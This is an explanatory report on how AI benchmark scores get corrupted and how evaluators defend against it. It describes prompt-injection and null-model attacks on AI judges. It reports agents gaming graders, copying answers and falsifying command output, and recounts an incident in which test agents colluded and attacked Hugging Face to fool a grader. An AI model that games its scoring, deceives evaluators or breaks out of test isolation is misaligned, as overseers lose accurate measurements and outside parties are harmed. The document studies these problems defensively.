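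A system's answer can contain text aimed at the judge instead of the task, such as an instruction to award full marks. It may also exploit a weakness in the judge that doesn't involve instructions. Correcting for the judge's average biases doesn't help much here, because the company that built the system can look for a new weakness.

An AI judge may come from the same developer as the system it scores and share its training data. If both learned that an outdated programming technique is good practice, the judge will approve code repairs that use it. The developer can also study the judge closely or change it between tests. The relationship is unusually close in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark of general requests, because the version of GPT-4 that judges each system's answers compares them with answers it wrote itself.

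An evaluator can detect favouritism by having several judges mark all the systems. Suppose company X's judge scores X's system 10 points above a rival's, while two unrelated judges put the gap at 3 points. The extra 7 points suggest favouritism, though X's judge might instead be better at spotting a real strength. If the evaluator can't tell which, it should publish the result without that judge's marks.

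### Empty answers that won high marks

In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model" that gave the same answer to every question. The judge was a version of GPT-4. Simple attempts at persuasion won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's own form, so that the judge confused it with the real question and answers. After an automated search for a better opening, this single answer achieved the following results:

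| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers developed the constant answer on a separate public set of questions, so hiding the benchmark's questions would not have stopped them. Because the answer was short, AlpacaEval's correction for length raised the answer's score from 76.9% to 86.5%.

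Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness that needs no such trick. They noticed it when a model they were training began to produce only stock phrases that introduce a solution, because the judge kept rewarding them. They then gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, such as a punctuation mark or one of these phrases. The judges had to say whether the response was correct. On a set of questions from many subjects, they wrongly accepted these shares:

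| Judge | Average for ten empty responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues retrained the smallest judge on 160,000 ordinary marking examples and 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong. It learned to reject the empty responses while still agreeing closely with human markers. An earlier judge trained only on the ordinary examples still accepted one stock phrase more than 10% of the time on another set of questions. Retraining works well, but only against weaknesses that someone has already found.

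### How reliable judges are in 2026

The best judges of 2025 rarely accepted empty responses, but researchers have found other weaknesses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of this work, describes an attacker who controls only one answer and can't see the competing ones. The attacker writes stand-ins for the rival answers and uses them to refine the manipulative answer. The review also describes attacks that use emojis to push a judge screening for harmful text towards the wrong verdict. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in benchmarks for AI agents, one of which involves instructions hidden in answers.

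*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that AI judges do not reliably measure how well models resist attacks designed to make them misbehave. It cites evidence that judges become more overconfident when they grade answers from unfamiliar models or answers produced under attack. Repeated attempts can also make a model look less safe than it is, because each one gives the judge another chance to label a harmless answer as harmful. If a judge makes this mistake with 5% of harmless answers, an attacker who gets only harmless answers in 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of being credited with at least one success.

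A judge can also rule differently on the same case when nobody is trying to influence it. Epstein studied this with an exercise based on wargaming, where referees have long had to decide whether a move succeeds without having a correct answer. A player proposes an action and states its chance of success. The referee sets a target number, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus any bonus, reaches it. Epstein replayed 378 actions from nine games with the original dice rolls, so any change in the outcome came from the referee.

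One player, for example, gave an action a 60% chance of success, and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own numbers, it chose a target of 12 and no bonus, so the action failed.

Epstein compared judges that could adjust the rulebook's numbers with judges that set the numbers themselves:

| Change | Outcomes changed when adjusting the rulebook | Outcomes changed when judging freely |
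|---|---|---|
| Running Opus 5 again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Running Gemini 3.1 Pro again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

The amount of freedom mattered more than the choice of judge. Most of the change from replacing the judge was ordinary inconsistency. The replacement itself added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that effect.

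An overall pass rate can hide these changes. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. In the repair test, a judge that changed 15% of its 190 verdicts on a second run would reverse about 28. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the number of passes would typically move by only about 5. The ranking might hardly change, but a customer who needs one kind of repair could get a very different impression.

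Epstein's preprint covers one exercise from the author's own project. The exercise has no correct answers, so the preprint measures consistency but not accuracy, and a judge tied to a bad rule can be consistently wrong. The assumption that judges marking AI systems' work against written criteria behave the same way is still untested.

### Protecting an AI judge

The harness should separate the answer from the judge's instructions. It can encode the answer so that nothing in it resembles the marking form's layout, and tell the judge to treat it only as material to mark. This addresses the weakness behind the null model, but a language model still reads both parts as text and may follow an instruction in the answer. Separation also doesn't reduce length bias or the effect of stock phrases. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge compares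 the response only with the correct answer, greatly reduced the problem of empty responses. That isn't possible when a task has no single correct answer.

A panel of different judges can reduce the influence of any one judge. Epstein cites work by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different developers showed less bias than a single large judge and agreed more closely with people. Using the median of the panel's scores instead of the average also prevents one extreme score from moving the result far.

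Panels fail when their members share a bias. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 20% of empty answers. A majority vote accepts only about 10% if their mistakes are independent, but still accepts 20% if all three accept the same empty answers.

A majority vote can do worse than the best judge on the panel. For one stock phrase, Zhao and colleagues measured false acceptance rates of 73% for Llama 3 70B, 67% for Qwen2.5 72B and 29% for GPT-4o. If their errors were independent, a majority of the three would accept the phrase about 61% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o alone. The three models come from different companies, so choosing judges from different developers doesn't guarantee different weaknesses. Before choosing judges, the evaluator should give every candidate judge the same empty, padded and manipulative answers and check whether they fail on the same ones.

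Disagreement within a panel may not help identify doubtful verdicts either. In Epstein's exercise, the spread of the four judges' ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel overturned the rulebook. The judges could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Human reviewers can independently check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts. If the judge makes an obvious mistake in 2% of its verdicts, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. The evaluator should draw a separate sample for each company, because a sample of 100 spread over 20 companies would contain only about five answers from any one company that cheated. A person would notice the null model at once, but human reviewers may share the judge's preference for long or confident answers, so they should mark the work before they see the judge's verdict.

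The evaluator can also require the judge to record its reasons, which helps a reviewer notice when the judge misread a repair or followed an instruction hidden in a comment. However, a judge may write a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict. Epstein recommends both recorded reasons and human audits but has tested neither.

Another protection is to give the judge less influence. If the twelve checks determine 85% of a repair's score and the readability judge determines 15%, even a completely corrupted judge can move the total by at most 15 points out of 100, though that is still enough to change the order of two systems with close scores.

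The evaluator should then report how much the scores depend on the judge. Epstein did this for the chances of success implied by the judges' numbers. Differences between the actions explained 34% of the variation, the choice of judge 1%, the amount of freedom 0.2%, and the interaction between the last two 5.6%. The remaining 59% was unexplained and came partly from the judges' own inconsistency. Publishing only the 1% would make a judge seem far more dependable than it was.

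Epstein therefore proposes that evaluators also state how many verdicts change when the same judge marks the work again, and how many verdicts each conclusion depends on. In the exercise, a conclusion that depended on 190 verdicts stayed the same through almost every change of judge, while one that depended on 15 changed in every repeat run. If the repair test's evaluator concludes from a dozen repairs that a system writes unreadable database code, the evaluator should run the judge again before publishing.

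## AI agents that tamper with their own scoring

A voter or an AI judge sees only the finished answer, but in the repair test an agent works on a computer before it submits anything. If that computer holds the twelve checks, or can reach a website with the original repair, the agent can earn credit without repairing the library's program. Evaluators of older systems could usually assume that the system would stay within the task. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, argues that this assumption is no longer safe with agents and points to PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train a language model. Some agents trained their models on the test data, downloaded models that others had already trained, or misused access keys they had found.

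### Finding the answer or fooling the grader

Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records and sorted the successful cheating they found into two groups. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer. Some agents found walkthroughs of hacking challenges online, and others looked up newer versions of a program in which the fault was already fixed. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring, for example by writing code that passes the specific checks and does nothing else.

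| Benchmark | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 0.3% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | – | 4.8% |

The figures are the share of records in which an agent succeeded by cheating. On the 190-task repair test, a system would get less than one undeserved pass at a rate of 0.3% and about nine at 4.8%, enough to change the ranking. All the figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

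Other tests have produced much higher rates. In a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

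NIST (2025) warned that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. Both may be right, because a stronger model could try to cheat as often as a weaker one but succeed more often.

### Eight flaws in benchmark design

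Wang and colleagues set out to find the openings in benchmarks before agents could use them. They collected reported cases of cheating, traced each one to a fault in the benchmark's design and arrived at eight classes of flaw:

| Flaw | How it could appear in the repair test |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share a computer, so the agent can change files that the grader uses |
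| Answers within reach | The original repair is still in the program's stored history |
| Running the agent's code inside the grader | The grader executes whatever the agent submits, with the grader's own powers |
| Instructions to an AI judge | A comment in the code tells the readability judge to give full marks |
| Weak text matching | The grader gives credit if the word "fixed" appears in the output |
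| Gaps in the scoring logic | The checks test one date, so a repair that works only for that date passes |
| Trusting results the agent can alter | The grader accepts a pass/fail report written on the agent's computer |
| Too many permissions | The agent has internet access or administrator rights that the task doesn't require |

The researchers then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. It first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles material that an agent controls. Next, it searches the code for the eight flaws. Finally, it builds an attack and refines it to get the highest score it can without solving any tasks. The attack must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions a model would have during a real test.

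In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten widely used benchmarks and built attacks that earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for the same attack to work on all of them.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is, because a single flaw in a shared grader can do more damage than dozens of faulty tasks. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The most successful attacks mainly exploited poor isolation and graders that accepted results an agent could alter. Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers, which includes running trial attacks before release.

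IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the stored histories of the projects it was tested on. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

BenchJack's near-perfect scores show what is possible rather than what agents usually do. Its auditing agent could read a benchmark's entire code before planning its attack. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to look for shortcuts but showed them only the task description, not the grader's code. The models cheated successfully on 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. An AI judge decided which successes were cheating, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

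On Terminal-Bench 2.0, these attackers could cheat on 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack's attack worked on nearly all tasks in its Terminal-Bench audit. Evaluators should therefore expect a test to become much easier to attack if the grader's code leaks.

### Attacking a test in order to repair it

Benchmark maintainers usually wait until somebody reports a cheat, then remove the score and correct that one grader. Zhong and colleagues automated the search and the repair with what they call a hacker–fixer loop, published in June 2026. It uses three AI agents, a hacker, a fixer and a solver:

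1. The solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never succeeds, the researchers exclude the task.
2. The hacker tries up to three times to earn credit without doing the task. If it fails every time, the loop ends.
3. The fixer studies the successful attack and changes the grader to block it.
4. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the changed grader accepts its work, the change stays. Otherwise, the loop undoes the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.
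5. The hacker attacks the new grader, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

The hacker has to attack again because blocking one route often leaves others open. In one task, an agent had to install software for a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents found three separate ways to fake this, and a check that blocked one would have left the other two open.

Without the solver, the fixer could stop all cheating by rejecting everything. In the repair test, it might forbid any change to the file that calculates late fees, which would prevent agents from cheating by editing that file but also from repairing the fault.

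The loop is more effective when the hacker can read the grader's code, which helps it find weaknesses it would be unlikely to guess. Letting fixers share general repairs also helps, because a fix developed for one task then protects others that use the same grading software.

The researchers tried the loop on KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the results. For the known exploits, the researchers described a published trick and asked Gemini to carry it out, while for the new attacks it had to find its own.

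| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits that succeed | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, new attacks that succeed | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits that succeed | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, new attacks that succeed | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench was easier to protect because its tasks share one grader. The final grader for its first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench has more varied tasks, and its known exploits came from human researchers, who had some ideas that the loop's hacker never found. An attacker who makes several attempts also succeeds more often than the table shows. With three tries per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still get credit for new attacks on 30% of the hardened Terminal Bench tasks, down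 from 56% before hardening.

For KernelBench, the researchers had saved time by replacing the solver with one stored solution, which didn't use a standard method for loading custom code. When the fixer blocked that method, the stored solution still passed, so nobody noticed that the final grader rejected every honest attempt in the evaluation. The researchers then added a step in which the fixer loosened the rules, which restored the 98% acceptance rate without letting the attacks back in. The mistake is good evidence that the solver is needed and must try a variety of honest solutions.

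Even with a varied solver, acceptance of honest attempts on Terminal Bench fell by 11 percentage points. In a task about debugging a statistical program, the fixer added checks that blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that legitimately changed the formula. A system that never cheated could therefore score lower after an evaluator hardens its test. The evaluator should rerun older systems before comparing them with new ones.

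### Flaws that a patch cannot fix

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks that BenchJack had broken. The repairs stopped almost every original attack. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, only four of the repairs cut its success rate by more than half, and it could still cheat widely on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

Those four repairs were made to AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld. Both studies therefore indicate that one repair is rarely enough and that several rounds can help a sound design. BenchJack's repairs also need a check like the solver's, because a low attack success rate doesn't show that honest work still passes.

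Fixes to an evaluation fail when the agent and the grader run on the same computer. The evaluator can add a check for changes to the grader, but the agent may be able to alter that check too. A better design runs the grader where the agent can't access it. In the repair test, the harness could shut down the agent's computer, copy only the repaired source files to a clean one and run the twelve checks there.

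This doesn't solve the whole problem, because the checks have to run the agent's code. If that code runs inside the grading program, it could interfere with the verdict. The grader should therefore run the repaired library program separately, send it a book's due date and return date, and compare the fee it calculates with the correct amount. The library program can then give a wrong answer but can't record it as correct.

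Other tasks leave the grader no evidence of whether the agent did the work. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal Bench task in which the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. No grader confined to the test environment can distinguish this from ordinary deletion, so the evaluator must either give the grader access to the underlying disk or drop the task.

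Hardening a grader also cannot stop a company that runs the test itself from feeding the answers to its system. Zhong and colleagues exclude this kind of cheating from their method because whoever controls the harness can bypass any protection in the code.

### Whether the repairs hold against stronger models

An evaluator has to harden its test with the models it has, but future models may be better at attacking it. Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as hacker and fixer, and tested the KernelBench repairs against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They also tried versions of the loop without its two additions. These are the shares of new attacks that succeeded:

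| How the repairs were made | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 76% | 61% |
| Hacker can't read the grader, fixers don't share | 20% | 61% |
| Hacker can't read the grader, fixers share | 0% | 6% |
| Hacker can read the grader, fixers don't share | 0% | 0% |
| Hacker can read the grader, fixers share | 0% | 0% |

The basic loop greatly reduced the stronger Gemini model's success but had no effect on Claude's. Perhaps the two Gemini models look for similar tricks, so a grader hardened against one resists the other. An evaluator that tests its repairs only on one company's models could therefore be badly misled. When the weaker model could read the grader's code, its repairs stopped both stronger models, because it could look for weaknesses directly instead of guessing. In one case, it found that the score compared the submitted program's speed with a reference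 program's, so slowing the reference would raise the score. None of 49 attackers without the code found this.

The 0% figures call for some caution because the attackers in these tests could not read the grader, and the researchers scored one stored set of attacks against every version of it. An agent that could study the final version might still get through. The loop's own hacker was still finding new attacks when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds, some of which only shared repairs.

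The grader didn't improve steadily either. Once the researchers had loosened the overly strict rules, only 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's new attacks succeeded against the grader from round two, but 61% succeeded against the one from round five. By round eight, the success rate was 0%. An evaluator should keep every successful attack and rerun it after each change to the grader.

A defence built with a weaker model can therefore hold against a stronger one if the weaker model has better information. That advantage disappears if the stronger model learns how the grader works. Zhong and colleagues suggest updating the hacker regularly, since models of the same generation are likely to think of similar attacks. Whenever a much more capable model appears, the repair test's evaluator could rerun the loop before publishing that model's score.

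### How to score a run in which the agent cheated

If an agent cheats despite these precautions, the evaluator has to decide how to score the run. Suppose a system solves 120 of the 190 repair tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 50. Its score is 63% if cheating counts as failure, 74% if it counts as success and 71% if the evaluator discards those 20 runs.

Evaluators can count a run in which the agent cheated as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it, but none of the resulting scores clearly measures the system's true ability. Counting the run as a failure can understate the agent's skill, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work. Counting it as a success assumes that the agent could have done the work. Discarding such runs can leave a test that is too easy, because agents may cheat most on the hardest tasks.

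The choice mattered far more when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden checks. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

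| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates vary so much because a time horizon depends heavily on the few longest tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left METR with no results for several of them. The model's rank also depends on how METR treats those runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus.

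METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. The model's cheating therefore led the outside evaluator to rely partly on the company's own figures.

Counting cheating as failure is a sensible rule for a leaderboard, because a company then gains nothing when its agent cheats. The rule is less suitable for a test of dangerous abilities. An agent that breaks into the grader during a hacking test has shown that it can hack, even though it hasn't solved the task. If the evaluator records only a failure, the system could look safer than it is. The evaluator should therefore report what the agent did, whatever score the run receives.

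METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. The repair test's evaluator should tell every system whether it may search the web or edit the checks. If the evaluator finds cheating, it can close the loophole and rerun those tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark on which an agent must use a specified security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

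Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. Within hours, they worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce a correct one for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the cheat would have worked.

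According to METR, the agents spent the next few days trying to make a false success look genuine. Their projects included replacing the target program with an easier one, interfering with the grading and falsifying their transcripts. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the grader for the others. METR says that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and that the main aim was to learn how the grader worked.

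OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. The accounts overlap, since a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. But it relies on the agents' written reasoning, and METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts.

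Agents' belief that the grader was strict seems to have discouraged them from using a cheat that would have succeeded, but it also gave them a reason to falsify their records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false command output, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The examples METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

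OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This statement and METR's finding may both be true, despite their apparent conflict, if no agent edited the stored log and the log accurately recorded false output. If so, besides storing transcripts out of an agent's reach, the evaluator needs a separate record, made outside the agent's computer, of which commands actually ran. In METR's cases, the preparations for the deception were still visible in the transcripts, so a careful reviewer could have found them.

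The incident shows that impossible tasks can threaten an evaluator's security as well as make its results less accurate. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in. Evaluators could limit time and failed attempts, although strict limits might lead them to underestimate what a system can do.

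Separate test runs also must not share a service through which agents can leave messages. Giving each run its own copy of any software it needs would be safer. OpenAI also recommends using several independent protections, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. It further recommends that evaluators regularly use their own AI agents to attack the test environment.

Someone must also have the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the run didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

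OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards in its products in order to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that its usual harness and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An outside evaluator that tests for dangerous abilities may also have to switch off such safeguards, and would then have to rely more on its own security. AISI came close to a similar incident when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service and used it to try to enter AISI's evaluation systems. The model did no damage, which AISI attributes to the security of those systems.

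### Preventing cheating or finding it afterwards

Wang and colleagues favour preventing cheating over reviewing transcripts for it, because review is expensive, often misses cheating and can't begin until an agent has cheated. Closing a loophole also protects every later run. But prevention works only against attacks that somebody has thought of, and it can reject honest work.

Transcript review can reveal tricks that nobody expected. Human reviewers can also judge whether an unusual solution is cheating or just clever, which a fixed rule may get wrong. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them.

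The reviewers can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. In AISI's tests, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AI reviewers also make mistakes. METR's automated search missed false output from the agent that had started the message exchange.

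A rough calculation shows why an evaluator needs both hardening and review. If an agent tried to cheat on 14% of the 190 repair tasks, GPT-5.4's rate on AISI's tests, it would make about 27 attempts. At the 39% success rate on Terminal Bench before hardening, it would gain 10 or 11 false passes. At the hardened rate of 17%, it would gain 4 or 5, and reviewers who caught four in five of those would leave about one. These rates come from different tests, and the calculation assumes that successful attacks are no harder for reviewers to spot than failed ones.

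The evaluator can check its reviewers by including a few tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so any pass must involve cheating. Zhong and colleagues describe earlier research using this method. After the Hugging Face incident, it would be reckless to run such tasks with internet access or alongside other agents, but they could be useful in a completely closed environment.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI reported related incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may have become more honest or learned to avoid detection. METR says that an evaluator can't tell which from an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

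## Systems specially prepared for the test

An evaluator can protect its questions and its grader and still mislead buyers if the system it tested isn't the one they get. The repair test's score of 70% is useful to the bank only if the company sells it the same model with the same settings, and if the model works as carefully for the bank as it did for the evaluator. The tested system and the product can differ in four ways:

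| Difference | How it could appear in the repair test |
|---|---|
| Special version | The company submits a model trained for repairs and sells a more general one |
| Special configuration | The company sells the tested model but gives it less time to reason and fewer tools |
| Silent change | Two months after the test, the company replaces the model with a cheaper copy and keeps the name |
| Recognition of the test | The model works carefully when a task looks like a test and carelessly at the bank |

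Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena. A company chooses its versions, settings and updates, so a rule can hold it responsible for them. During training, a model can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which is harder to regulate. Organisations that test computers and cars have faced similar problems for decades.

### Features built for one benchmark

In the 1980s, makers of database systems competed to show whose product could process the most bank transactions per second. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) recounts how they often left out the parts of a common test that slowed their systems down. In 1988, eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to write proper tests and police the results.

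The TPC required vendors to run its tests on commercially available software, but a vendor could still add a feature to its product that was useful only for the benchmark. In April 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of doing this with an option called discrete transactions, which Standish said a typical customer wouldn't use. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and that they didn't mention such features.

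Benchmark specials, features added just to improve test results, were hard to distinguish from honest tuning. A contributor to an online database forum argued in *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993) that they are "in the eye of the beholder", since many honest tuning options help only one kind of application. According to a former insider's account in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), Oracle's rival DEC added a feature only if some class of real applications could use it, but interpreted every unclear benchmark rule in its own favor.

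In September 1993, the TPC banned any product, technology or pricing whose main purpose is to improve benchmark results without helping real applications. The specification of a later benchmark, TPC (2010), lists questions for judging a suspicious feature, including these:

- Does the vendor document and support it?
- Do restrictions make it useless outside the benchmark?
- Does the vendor discourage customers from using it?
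- Are customers in the relevant market using it, or likely to?

The judges weigh the answers together and need only a clear preponderance of evidence. This standard suits the problem because outsiders can rarely prove why a company built something.

The ban covers pricing because TPC results include the cost of the system. IT Jungle (2004) reported that some of the worst gaming of one TPC test involved prices. Vendors could simulate the users but had to count the cost of the terminals those users would need, so they soon created special low-cost terminals.

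The TPC never formally decided whether Oracle's option was a benchmark special. Oracle chose not to test the option against the new clause and withdrew all its results by October 1994. The TPC can remove a result after a challenge, but by then the false claim has already harmed competitors, so the TPC also created a group of certified auditors who must approve every result before publication.

These rules allow legitimate preparation. The best score on the TPC's first benchmark rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, and Shanley concludes that real-world performance can't have risen as much. Some of the gain came from better products and some from vendors learning how best to run the test.

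### A compiler that knew the benchmark

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) measures processors by timing them on real programs. A compiler translates each program into instructions for the processor, so a vendor can raise its score by improving the compiler. SPEC (2020) allows this if the improvement also speeds up programs outside the test suite and the vendor recommends it for those programs.

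In early 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had broken this rule. The compiler used advance knowledge of one test program's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC added a notice to more than 2,600 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates that the compiler optimisation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Because the overall score is a geometric mean of ten programs, a 5% rise would require the affected program to run about 63% faster. Such a trick can be visible in the detailed results. In ServeTheHome's example, a server with newer, faster processors and a later compiler without the optimisation was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on the tenth.

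TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* credits an internal SPEC audit with the discovery. SPEC doesn't employ independent auditors. It assumes in its rules that testers are honest, and it relies on peer review and on other people being able to reproduce a result. The penalty was mild, since SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimisation but left the old ones in its database with the notice attached. By then, Intel had dropped the optimisation from its newer compiler.

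A reader of ServeTheHome suggested an innocent explanation, that Intel's engineers had found a pattern common to several programs and tuned for it using this one. SPEC's rule depends on which programs benefit, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the engineers intended. The TPC's rule depends on a feature's main purpose, which is harder to establish.

### Competitors as reviewers

In MLPerf, a group of benchmarks for machine-learning hardware and software, competitors do much of the policing. The organiser, an industry consortium called MLCommons, lets every company that enters a round examine the others' code and logs before the results are published. Under the template schedule, companies have a week to file objections, a week to argue over them and a week to make corrections, and the results appear in the fourth week.

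Companies vote on objections to their own entries, but so do their rivals, which MLCommons calls a "balance of interests". A two-thirds majority can exclude a deceptive entry, and the committee may waive errors that change performance by less than 2%. MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines* also let an auditor pick any test and ask the company to reproduce its result on the same system. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that skips the review to label its result unverified.

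MLCommons' *Inference rules* forbid systems from detecting a benchmark and behaving differently because of it. They also invalidate results that nobody can replicate.

Rivals have the knowledge and the motive to find tricks, but they may also agree to tolerate a trick they all use. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it finds violations. AI companies could review each other's settings and harnesses in the same way, but they couldn't review full transcripts of a secret test without seeing its questions.

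### Volkswagen's emissions software

US law prohibits defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. Regulators mostly tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, at a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had run. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

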